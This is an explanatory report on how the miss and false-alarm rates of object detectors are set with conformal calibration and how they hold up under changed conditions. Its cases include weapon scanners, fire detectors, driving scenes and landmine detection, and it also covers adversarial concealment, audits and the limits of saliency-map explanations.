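An average guarantee could suit an agency that calibrates hundreds of scanners, each with its own images, because the good and bad thresholds would balance out. A school that buys one system, or an army that installs the same threshold on every drone, has more reason to ask for the 95% version because it relies on a single threshold.

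### How many images does a limit need?

With 98 images and no misses, the left side of the conformal rule is 1/99, slightly more than 1%. Fewer than 99 images therefore can't support a 1% limit, however good the detector is. The Neyman-Pearson rule needs enough images that zero misses would be unlikely if the true miss rate were at the limit. The rule of three uses the same reasoning.

| Limit on misses | Fewest images, average guarantee | Fewest images, 95% guarantee |
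|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer images than this, the conformal rule uses the lowest possible threshold. A scanner that gives each bag one score would then raise an alarm for every bag, which meets the limit but is useless.

With only the minimum of 99 images, the developer has to set the threshold at the lowest score among them, so one blurred picture could determine how many innocent passengers the staff search. The images must also show different guns in different bags, not repeated frames of the same pistol.

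The developer must choose the limit before looking at the calibration results. The guarantee is invalid if the developer tries limits of 1%, 2% and 5% and keeps whichever gives a convenient number of false alarms. It is also invalid if the developer uses the same images to choose between detectors, unless the chosen detector is then calibrated on new images.

### Margins around boxes do not count misses

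Much of the research on conformal prediction for object detectors concerns the position and class of the boxes. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) calculates a margin of error for each side of a box in street scenes. If at most 10% of objects may have an outline outside the margins, each of the four sides may fall outside its margin for at most 2.5% of objects. With 399 held-out objects, the margin for the left side would be the 390th smallest error on that side.

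A fixed margin is too wide for a clear, nearby car and may be too narrow for one half hidden behind a bus. Ries and colleagues therefore scale the margin by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty about each side of the outline. Across three collections of driving images, scaling gave an improvement of up to 39% in a score that penalises wide margins and errors, without reducing the share of outlines inside the margins.

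Such margins could help a system that has to aim, but they do not limit the number of missed objects. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 lorries, and the margins contain the true outlines of 57. Coverage is 95% of the detected lorries, but the other 40 have no box to put a margin around. To control misses, the developer has to calibrate the confidence threshold itself, using a loss that counts every real object.

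### Sequential conformal risk control

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) first calibrates the confidence threshold, then the margins around the remaining boxes and the list of possible classes for each box. It uses 2,500 photographs from the COCO collection for calibration and another 2,500 for testing.

Andéol and colleagues set limits for a detector called DETR of 2% on the average shortfall in the number of boxes, 5% on position errors and 5% on class errors. The measured shortfall was 1.8%. The combined loss for position and class was 8.5%, within the total limit of 10%. The software kept an average of 18.9 boxes per image, compared with 14.4 when the limit on the shortfall was 3%. They did not limit the number of false boxes.

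The "shortfall" compares the number of boxes with the number of objects and ignores where the boxes are, so it is a weaker measure than it sounds. An image with four lorries and four boxes on sheds has no shortfall. The missed lorries count only in the next step, when the software pairs each real object with a nearby box and enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the objects. An enlarged box could then cover a lorry that the detector never recognised.

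The method can also meet its limits with output that is of little use to a guard, because the list of possible classes is too long or the boxes are too large. When the software paired objects and boxes by position alone, the boxes grew by only about 6% in length and width, but the average list contained 44 of COCO's 80 classes. Pairing them by class alone cut the list to about one class but made the boxes 15 times as long and wide. A mixture of the two gave lists of about nine classes and boxes 1.4 times as long and wide.

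A guarantee may hide a fault in the software. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* repeated some of the tests with another detector, YOLOv8x, and Andéol and colleagues' own code. In one configuration, the boxes had to grow to 1.24 times their original size, compared with the published figure of 4.54. The likely cause is an error in the code that misplaces boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. Processing eight images at a time raised the figure to 4.70, although this check used only 600 photographs. If so, many boxes in the published tests were in the wrong place, and the error rates stayed close to their limits because calibration enlarged the boxes.

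### What the average counts

Averaging the loss by image can hide many misses. Suppose a detector is calibrated on 100 images. Ninety show one lorry each, and the detector finds all of them. The other ten each show a convoy of 20 lorries, and it finds half of each convoy. The average loss per image is 5%, but the detector has missed 100 of the 290 lorries, or 34%.

Empty images cause a worse problem, because Andéol and colleagues give an image without objects a loss of zero. If only 50 of 1,000 calibration images contained a gun, a detector that missed every gun would have an average loss of 5% and would satisfy a limit of 6%. Developers of a weapon detector should therefore calibrate it only on images that contain weapons.

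*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* uses a stricter loss than a count of boxes: the share of real objects in each image that have no correctly placed box above the threshold. It does not penalise confusion between similar classes, such as cars and lorries. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, reduces the task to deciding, for each image, whether to raise the alarm, so a badly placed box around a fire does not count as an error.

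### The price in false alarms

Sandireddy tested two public detectors on the 4,306 test images of the D-Fire collection, splitting the images in half at random 200 times. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the first detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the second missed 8.4%. Keeping misses within 5% required a threshold of about 0.28 for the first and 0.42 for the second.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* set a separate threshold for each kind of weather in DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, sand and snow, and another for night-time images from the larger BDD100K collection. It also describes a study by Hulsman and others, who looked for lung nodules in scans.

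| Test | Limit on misses | Misses measured | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and smoke | 10% | 9.8–9.9% | 0.5–1.5% of harmless images |
| Fire and smoke | 5% | 4.8–4.9% | 1.2–3.0% of harmless images |
| Fire and smoke | 1% | 0.9–1.0% | 6.7–21.9% of harmless images |
| Traffic in bad weather | 20% | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 per image |
| Traffic at night | 20% | within the limit | 43–117 per image |
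| Lung nodules that at least three doctors marked | 10% | 8.7% | 2.25 per scan |

All the tests met their limits on average, but the number of false alarms varied widely. A detector that raises 117 false alarms per image would produce about 420,000 an hour from a camera that supplies one image a second, and would still miss up to a fifth of the objects. The number of false alarms also depends on how a target is defined. When Hulsman and others included nodules that fewer doctors had marked, false alarms rose to 118 per scan.

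When targets are rare, the strictest limits on missed objects add especially many false alarms for each extra target found. Suppose that ten of 10,000 camera images show a fire. If the limit were tightened from 5% to 1%, one of Sandireddy's detectors would find about 0.4 more of the ten on average and raise about 690 more false alarms, or nearly 1,800 for each extra fire image found.

The number of false alarms also depends on how the software combines boxes. Treating the three strongest boxes in an image as independent pieces of evidence gave the fewest false alarms at every limit. For example, three boxes with scores of 0.40 give the image a score of 1 − 0.60³, or 0.78. Ignoring boxes that covered less than 0.1% of the image, which was intended to remove noise, caused the most false alarms at the 1% limit. Some of the hardest images contained only a small, distant fire, so the threshold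 had to fall almost to zero to catch them.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* instead proposes a setting λ, the number of false alarms that the user would accept to avoid one miss. By the rule from the concert hall example, the software keeps a box if its calibrated probability of being right is at least 1/(1 + λ). Choosing λ does not fix the miss rate in advance. The project plans to combine the two methods by using the conformal rule to find the smallest λ that keeps misses within a limit. Users could then raise λ but not lower it below that value. For some pairs of limits on misses and false alarms, no λ meets both, because a single detector can achieve only certain combinations of the two.

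### Limits that no threshold can meet

Some objects get no box at any score threshold. In the driving images, YOLOv8x missed between 11% and 18% of objects even when the software kept every box with a score of at least 0.001. No threshold could reduce misses to 10%, so the conformal guarantee does not apply at that limit. To meet that limit, the developer would need a better detector, a better camera or a different kind of sensor.

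The fire detectors also drew no box on some images of fires, including a tiny fire on the horizon and a faint plume in haze. Sandireddy's rule gives such images a score of zero. If their share of all fire images exceeds the limit on missed fires, the threshold falls to zero and every image raises the alarm, which meets the limit but makes the detector useless.

Enlarging the predicted boxes can't recover objects that the detector missed entirely. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a study of railway signals that kept the confidence threshold fixed at 0.3 and enlarged the boxes until they covered enough of the signals. Two of the three detectors could not reach the required coverage, because some images had no box to enlarge.

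Before anyone installs the system, a supplier who promises a miss rate of 5% should be able to show the share of targets that the detector misses at its lowest threshold. If that share is 11%, calibration can't reduce the miss rate to 5%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The conformal guarantee holds on average, over future targets drawn in the same way as the calibration images and over the sets of calibration images the developer might have collected. It does not apply to each image separately. Andéol and colleagues point out that guaranteeing a rate for every image would require further assumptions.

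Sandireddy's results show that an average miss rate can conceal large differences between types of image. With a 5% limit, the two detectors missed less than 1% of the images that contained both fire and smoke, but 8.2% and 8.6% of those with smoke alone. This is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

The detector could miss a rare type of weapon much more often. Suppose that eight of the 499 guns are home-made and the detector misses four of them but no others. The threshold still meets the 1% limit, but the detector misses half of the home-made guns, and an attacker who knew this would choose a home-made gun.

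People may also misread the limit as the chance that an unflagged bag holds a gun, which depends on the base rate too. If one bag in 1,000 holds a gun and the scanner misses 1% of guns, roughly one unflagged bag in 100,000 holds one. If half of all bags held guns, the chance would be at least about one in 100.

### Separate limits for separate groups

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog in the DAWN images, above the 20% limit. With a separate threshold for fog, the miss rate there fell within the limit, as it did in the other conditions.

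Each group then needs enough images of its own. With a 1% limit for each of ten types of weapon, a developer needs at least 990 images in total for the average guarantee, or 2,990 for 95% confidence about each type separately. To be 95% sure that all ten types are within the limit at once, the developer could allow each type a 0.5% chance of exceeding it, which takes at least 528 images per type, or 5,280 in all. For the 432 combinations of conditions in the earlier military example, even the average guarantee needs about 43,000 targets.

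The driving project had 187 usable images of traffic in rain. It used half of them, about 93, for calibration, which is too few to support a 1% limit even with a perfect detector.

Rare events may never supply enough cases to guarantee a low miss rate. Tong and colleagues tried to predict state-led mass killings from historical records in which only 60 of 6,365 observations were such killings. They suggest that forecasters who want false alarms on no more than 40% of the other observations should accept 90% confidence of missing no more than 20% of the killings. A lower limit on misses would mean more false alarms.

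The system must also identify which group an image belongs to before it can apply the right threshold. Night can be identified with a clock, but the driving project's software could not reliably recognise fog from the camera image alone. Weapon type is harder still to identify in advance, because the scanner would have to detect a home-made gun before it could apply the threshold for home-made guns.

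Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this by calculating a threshold for each group and using the most cautious one for every image. This keeps each group within its own limit without anyone having to identify which group an image belongs to. However, the group that is hardest to detect then determines the number of false alarms across all images. If home-made guns need a threshold of 0.05 and ordinary pistols need one of 0.60, the scanner has to flag every bag that scores above 0.05.

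## What happens to a measured error rate when conditions change?

The scanner with a 1% limit on missed guns meets that limit only while passengers' guns resemble the 499 the developer used to set the threshold. After deployment, seasons change, staff replace cameras, and smugglers may learn what the scanner misses. Distribution shift is a difference between the test data and the data a system receives in use. Some shifts lower precision without changing recall, while others can raise precision even as recall falls sharply.

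### Four kinds of change

Targets can become rarer or more common, everything can look different, new kinds of object can appear, and people can hide things on purpose. The table gives the usual effect of each change, assuming that the number of targets changes only in the first row.

| Change | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets become rarer but look the same | same | same | falls | scores become too high |
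| New weather, camera, distance or place | usually falls | rises or falls | rises or falls | often worsens |
| New kinds of target | usually falls | same | usually falls | low scores become too low |
| New kinds of harmless object | same | may rise | falls if false alarms rise | high scores may become too high |
| Deliberate concealment | falls | same, unless there are decoys | falls | low scores become too low |

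If the cargo scanner screened ten threats instead of 100 among 10,000 harmless items, its precision would fall from 15% to under 2%. The base-rate correction can fix the scores in this case.

The mix of easy and hard conditions can also change, for example when a crew flies mostly at night with a system tested mostly by day. Patel and Jung (2026) show in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that if an error rate stays within its limit in each condition separately, it also stays within that limit for any mix of them, provided that each condition stays as it was in the test.

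The effects of changes in appearance are harder to predict. Project Maven's algorithms reportedly did poorly in snow, and the performance of face recognition in London and Cardiff varied from day to day even though every day was bright and dry. Fog might lower the scores of both real lorries and lorry-shaped rocks, which would reduce recall and false alarms.

Even large models trained on huge collections of pictures and text can fail on new kinds of object. *LAB-Det* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO, a detector that takes typed descriptions, had an average precision of 1.2 out of 100 on a specialised collection of surface defects when given only the defects' names.

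### Landmine detectors in another country

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors on pictures from Italy to find replica landmines lying on the ground, then tested them on pictures from the United States. They chose each detector's threshold on Italian pictures and kept it for the American test. The American pictures differed in background, slope, camera angle and distance, and the mines varied in size and colour.

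| Detector | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-S | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| YOLO-Worldv2-X | 79.3% | 38.6% | 95.1% | 52.0% |
| D-FINE-X | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 75.0% | 59.9% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

All 35 detectors missed more mines in the United States than in Italy. YOLOv12-S had the highest benchmark score in Italy, but its miss rate rose from 15% to 60%. D-FINE-X is more worrying for anyone who checks only the alerts. Its precision rose to 98%, so a team that dug at every marked spot would have found a mine almost every time, but the detector missed nearly two-thirds of the mines.

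RF-DETR-Large held up best. It uses DINOv2, a large image model trained on unlabelled pictures, which probably helped. But a smaller RF-DETR, also based on DINOv2, found only 46.8% of the American mines, fewer than the much older Faster R-CNN. YOLO-World, which was trained on pictures paired with text, lost half its recall. Large-scale pretraining therefore does not remove the need to test a detector in the new place. Lekhak and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences between detectors may be due to chance.

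When conditions change, misses often increase more than false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a test in which Oksuz and others applied a detector to a different collection of street scenes. At its chosen threshold, the detector missed 58% of the objects, but only 13% of its detections were wrong.

Labelling errors can also make performance appear to fall. In the original version of the landmine data, the labels for the two types of mine were swapped in the American pictures. Five YOLOv8 detectors had a mean average precision of 69.4% in Italy and 10.1% in the United States. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels and rescored the same predictions, the American figure rose to 35.0%. The labelling mistake accounted for about 25 of the 59 percentage points of the apparent drop.

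### Rain, snow and darkness

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in four other conditions. These are the results for Faster R-CNN. Recall and precision are for people, while calibration error covers all four object classes.

| Condition | Recall | Precision | Calibration error |
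|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 59% | 35% | 0.20 |
| Fog | 53% | 33% | 0.24 |
| Snow | 56% | 32% | 0.24 |
| Rain | 48% | 28% | 0.28 |
| Night | 39% | 31% | 0.26 |

At night the detector missed 61% of people instead of 41%, but its precision fell by only about four percentage points, so someone who watched only its alerts would hardly have noticed that it had got worse.

Precision for lorries fell from 53% in fog to 7% at night, mainly because the fog pictures contained 401 lorries and the night pictures only 22. Recall also fell, from 67% to 41%, but this had a smaller effect. The published rates imply that the number of false alarms fell too, from about 233 in the fog pictures to 118 in the night pictures, although the two sets had almost the same number of images.

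The clear pictures came from one collection and the others from a second, so the roads, cameras and vehicles may have differed as well as the weather. YOLO11m's average precision for buses fell by more than half in rain and snow, while for cars it fell by under 6% in rain and not at all in snow. There is no obvious reason why snow would hide buses but not cars, so the buses in the second collection may have looked different. Fog had almost no effect on most of these detectors, yet in the DAWN traffic pictures it was the only condition in which using a single threshold for all weather led to more misses than the limit allowed. Measured performance in fog therefore depends a good deal on which pictures are used for the test.

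### Did calibration and guarantees survive?

Faster R-CNN's confidence scores were poorly calibrated on clear days and worse in every other condition. DETR's calibration error rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night, but YOLO11m's fell from 0.021 to 0.014, even though its mean average precision fell by more than half. Calibration error does not count missed objects, and many boxes with scores near zero could also have kept it low.

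*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, finds that calibration often fails when conditions change and is hard to repair without labelled images from the new conditions. A correction fitted before the change can still help. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a test by Kuzucu and others in which isotonic regression, fitted without fog images, cut a detector's localisation-aware calibration error in artificial fog from 18.5% to 10.0%, but did not reduce the fog's effect on detection itself.

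*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the correction according to how familiar each detection looks. It estimates how densely the training data fill the model's internal feature space around each detection, and the correction's strength depends on this density. The paper reports better calibration than standard methods in both familiar and changed conditions, for a camera detector and a laser-scanner detector. The method depends on unfamiliar-looking detections being wrong more often in the new conditions, by roughly the amount it has learned to predict.

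Guarantees on error rates can also fail when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that a threshold set on clear days to keep the miss rate at or below 20% gave a miss rate of 28–36% at night. The mathematics was correct, but it assumes that new images are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, and night images are not exchangeable with daytime ones.

Patel and Jung tested a guarantee on false detections, using detectors that find cars in laser-scanner data. They set a threshold in clear weather so that, on average, no more than 10% of the accepted detections in each scan should be wrong. The actual share was about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The area under the ROC curve would not have revealed this increase on its own. It measures how well the detector separates right from wrong detections, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation,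 and it rose slightly in rain, from 0.84 to 0.86. But before the threshold was applied, 42% of the detections in rain were wrong, compared with 33% in clear weather, and they were spread differently over the scans.

These results depend on treating every scan as independent, although successive scans show the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted every scan, 168 of the 240 comparisons showed clearly whether the limit held. When they counted each continuous recording once, only five did. They had at most 12 recordings in rain for each test, and even 12 recordings with no false detections could not have supported a limit below about 26% at their level of confidence.

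### Separate thresholds and weighted images

The most direct repair is to calibrate a separate threshold for each condition, as the driving project did for its night-time images.

If the same conditions occur in use but in different proportions, the developer can give more weight to calibration images of the kind that has become more common. The weight of an image is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of meeting such an image in use divided by the probability of meeting it in the calibration set. For example, if a developer has 900 daytime and 100 night-time images of lorries but expects equal numbers of each in use, each night-time image gets a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1) and each daytime image a weight of about 0.56 (0.5/0.9).

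- Each daytime image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56.
- Each night-time image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.
- If the detector misses 36 lorries by day and ten at night, the weighted miss rate is (36 × 0.56 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 7%.

The unweighted figure would be 4.6%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains how to apply such weights to a conformal threshold. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the relationship between images and labels has not changed.

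Weighting reduces the information the data provide, because a few night images now carry half the total weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 360, so the 1,000 images give roughly as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

Weights can't replace missing images, so if the developer has no pictures taken in snow, no weight will make the daytime pictures represent it. Weights are easy to calculate for day and night but not for a new camera, because the developer would have to estimate how probable each picture is under both the old and new cameras. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) assumes that the weights are known, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* says that a full guarantee would also have to account for errors in estimating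 them.

### Bounds that loosen with distance

A developer who can't calculate weights can accept a weaker guarantee, based on the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two distributions, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Angelopoulos and Bates give an error limit that grows by up to twice the average distance between the calibration cases and the new one. If the original limit is 1% of guns missed, a distance of 0.01 raises it to about 3%, and a distance of 0.5 raises it to 100%, which makes the guarantee useless.

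Nobody knows the exact distance between the old and new images, but unlabelled images can show that it is large. If a program can tell old images from new ones 95% of the time, given equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. A program could easily do that for day and night images, so the distance gives no useful bound on the change in error rate between them, even if the detector works well on both. The bound is more useful for slow drift.

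For slow drift, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest giving recent cases more weight, for example by multiplying a case's weight by 0.99 each time a newer one arrives. The weights of the old cases never add up to more than 99, however many the developer keeps. The new case has a weight of 1, which is at least 1% of the total, so this weighting can't support a limit below 1% on misses.

### Two worlds with the same pictures

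The new error rate cannot be estimated from unlabelled images without further assumptions, although doing so would take much less work than labelling them. A simple example shows why.

Suppose an army has 1,000 new pictures of T-72 tanks, and its software labels 600 of them hostile. If those 600 tanks belong to the enemy and the other 400 to an ally, the software's recall is 100%. The pictures could be identical if the 600 belonged to the ally and the 400 to the enemy, but recall would then be 0%. Any method that uses only the pictures and the software's scores must give the same estimate of recall in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. Finding out who owned just one of the tanks would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

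Methods that estimate accuracy without labels rely on assumptions that rule out most of the possible error rates. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* assumes that the detector's probabilities are still calibrated, and adds up the chance that each reported box is wrong. Ten boxes with a probability of 90% would then contain one false alarm on average. On ordinary road pictures, the probabilities were wrong by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. But in fog, 17% of the boxes with a probability near 9% were real. For 1,000 such boxes, the method would predict about 910 false alarms, which is close to the true figure of about 830, but only about 90 real objects instead of 170.

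*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead derives a bound for image classifiers from how far a shift moves pictures in the model's internal features. Its tests altered the contrast, brightness, position and noise of existing pictures. The labels stayed valid because, for example, a slightly darker picture of a tank still shows the same tank. A new war in which the same model of tank had different owners would break the assumption that labels stay valid.

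### An opponent who chooses the input

An average miss rate applies when nobody deliberately selects the hard cases. Suppose there are 100 equally common ways to pack a gun, and a scanner always misses one of them. It misses 1% of guns overall, but a smuggler who knows which way works always gets through. If one gun carrier in 20 learns that method and uses it, the miss rate rises to about 6%. Conformal guarantees fail for the same reason, because the smuggler's bag is no longer a random draw from the same source as the calibration images.

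Random hand searches help because they don't depend on the image. If staff search 10% of bags at random, every bag has at least a 10% chance of being searched, however cleverly someone has packed it.

The kind of error may change as well as the rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested models against patterns designed to deceive them and found that, on unfamiliar driving footage, several models' errors shifted from missing objects towards misplacing or mislabelling them.

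Certified robustness is a proof that a model's output for a given image will stay the same under every change of a stated kind, such as any change to each pixel up to a set size. It gives a stronger guarantee than a test against known attacks. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 test images, and the proof succeeds for 700 of those. Its certified accuracy is 70%, because no change of the stated kind can make it wrong on those 700. For the other 200 correct images, it is unknown whether such a change could cause an error.

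The proof covers only the stated changes. If those are small changes to pixel values, it does not cover a gun hidden under a coat or a lorry parked in a barn. It also guarantees only that the model's output stays the same, so a model that wrongly labels a rifle as an umbrella could be certified to keep making that error. The 70% is still an average over test images, which may not resemble future images.

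### How many labelled cases reveal a doubled miss rate?

Operators can watch for change with a drift alarm, which compares new images or scores with old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It scores how unusual each image looks and flags a new image if it ranks among the most unusual 1% when placed with familiar ones. It may still flag up to 1% of familiar images by chance, so operators should look for a rise in the flag rate instead of reacting to each flag.

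A drift alarm measures changes in the images, which may have little to do with errors. It would not go off if the tanks changed owners, because they would look the same. Snow would probably set it off, although four of the five detectors in the test by Mahin and colleagues lost no average precision for cars in snow. The alarm is best used to decide when to collect new labels.

Only labelled cases can show that the miss rate itself has changed. Suppose a scanner used to miss 1% of guns, and an auditor wants to know if it now misses 2%. The auditor tests the scanner on 850 guns and reports an increase if it misses 14 or more.

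| True miss rate | Expected misses in 850 | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5 | about 5% |
| 2% | 17 | about 80% |

Even with 850 guns, the auditor has a one in five chance of overlooking a doubled miss rate. Reducing that chance to one in ten, with only a 1% chance of a false alarm, takes more than 1,700 guns.

The 850 test bags must all contain guns, because a scanner can't miss a gun in a harmless bag. If one bag in 1,000 holds a gun, a random audit would have to open about 850,000 bags to find that many. Testers would therefore need to plant mock weapons, and at ten a day the test would take nearly three months. They could finish sooner by pooling results from many checkpoints, but one broken scanner might not show up in the average.

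Repeating the audit also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve audits have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold as labels arrive, but *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that guarantees for such methods generally apply only in the long run or with a relaxed target.

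Large changes are much easier to catch. YOLOv12-S missed 15% of the mines in Italy and 60% in the United States. If a demining team placed ten replica mines in separate spots at a new site and rejected the detector if it missed four or more, the team would have about a 95% chance of catching a change that large and about a 5% chance of rejecting a detector that still worked as well as in Italy.

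## What can explanations of a model's output show about its errors?

A demining team that plants ten replica mines at a new site may find that its detector misses more of them than before, but it can't learn why from the count. Developers often look for the reason with an explanation method, which usually produces a saliency map. This is a picture that marks the image regions that, according to the method, influenced the output. If the map for a detected "lorry" marks only a shadow, the developer has a possible cause to investigate. Some researchers also present these maps as a way for operators to check a detector's output.

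### How the methods produce a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that uses gradients. A gradient measures how much a score would change if one of the numbers used to calculate it changed slightly. Inside a convolutional network, grids of numbers called feature maps record where patterns such as wheels or windows appear in the image. Grad-CAM processes the last set of feature maps in three steps.

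1. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in each feature map, which gives that feature map a weight.
2. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results.
3. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the image.

Suppose one feature map responds to wheels and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to sand and has a weight of −0.2. A position with a wheel response of 4 and a sand response of 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position with no wheel response and a sand response of 4 scores −0.8, which is set to zero. In two common networks the grid of positions is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A distant soldier 4 pixels wide and 12 high would be smaller than one cell.

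Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, hide random parts of the image instead and run the detector again. Their method, D-RISE, needs no access to the inside of the model. For each masked image, it compares the detector's new boxes with the original one and keeps the highest similarity:

similarity = IoU × similarity of the class probabilities × objectness

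Objectness is some detectors' estimate that a box contains an object of any kind. The saliency map is the sum of all the masks, each weighted by its similarity.

Suppose a detector labels a desert rock "lorry". The picture has four tiles, which show the rock, its shadow and two patches of bare sand. There are six ways to show two tiles and hide the other two.

| Visible tiles | Similarity to the original detection |
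|---|---|
| Rock and shadow | 0.90 |
| Rock and first sand tile | 0.20 |
| Rock and second sand tile | 0.20 |
| Shadow and first sand tile | 0.60 |
| Shadow and second sand tile | 0.60 |
| Both sand tiles | 0 |

Adding up the similarities for the masks that show each tile gives 2.10 for the shadow, 1.30 for the rock and 0.80 for each sand tile, so the shadow mattered most. The sand had no effect but still gets 0.80 because some masks that showed it also showed the rock or the shadow. Only the differences between tiles are therefore informative. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 random masks for most of their images, which took about 70 seconds per image with one detector and 170 with another.

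*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the score among the features. It uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for sharing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the features could appear. In the desert picture, the rock alone scores 0.20, the shadow alone 0.60 and the two together 0.90. The sand never changes the score, so its value is zero. The rock adds 0.20 if it appears before the shadow and 0.30 if it appears after it, so its value is 0.25. The shadow adds 0.60 or 0.70, so its value is 0.65. The three values add up to 0.90.

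An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of features. Even 16 tiles have 65,536 combinations, so the software usually estimates the values and treats groups of pixels as single features. *G-CAME* (2023) points out that masking methods can produce different explanations for the same object, depending on their settings.

### What SHAP is supposed to do for a military operator

*Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026) adds SHAP to a YOLOv8 detector that finds 12 classes of object in aerial images, including tanks, soldiers and civilian vehicles. The system, Digital Shield, had a precision of 90.7% and a recall of 88.3%. It calculates SHAP values for high-priority classes such as tanks, for detections with uncertain scores (0.4 to 0.6, for example) and whenever an operator requests them.

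Al-Omari and colleagues say operators can use the explanations to dismiss false alarms. Detectors often mistake shadows for lorries in bright deserts, and an explanation map could show whether a detection depended on a vehicle's chassis or on a shadow. They also expect fewer attacks on friendly forces, because the maps can highlight antennas, turret shapes and weapon positions.

The paper does not test any of these benefits. It gives no score for the quality of the explanations, shows one example picture, of military aircraft, and leaves the effect on operators outside its scope. The precision and recall measure the detector and would be the same without SHAP. The test set behind these figures is also inconsistently documented, since the paper describes it as 15% of the images, but its 1,396 images are only 5% of the total.

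The claim about friendly forces is especially doubtful. None of the 12 classes separates friendly vehicles from hostile ones, so an explanation of the label "tank" can't show whether the tank is friendly.

The usefulness of a saliency map also depends on the question it is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers still do not agree on what the maps are for, and distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?". An operator may want to know why the system chose "tank" over "armoured carrier". A map that highlights the tracks does not answer that, because many armoured carriers have tracks too.

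Dismissing alerts because of their maps could also remove more real targets than false alarms. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 alerts are correct, and that the map falls mainly on the object in 90% of the correct alerts and 70% of the false ones. An operator who dismisses every alert whose map falls mainly elsewhere removes 30 false alarms and 90 real targets. Precision rises only from 90% to 92%. If the figures were 99% and 20%, the same rule would remove 80 false alarms and only nine real targets. Finding out which case applies requires testing the rule on alerts with known answers.

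### Does the map depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that a useful saliency map should pass. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't explain what the trained network learned. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

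Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

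This casts doubt on Selvaraju and colleagues' earlier finding that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions. If the map barely depends on the weights, it is hard to see how it could show which weights are better. But two networks with different designs could still produce different maps.

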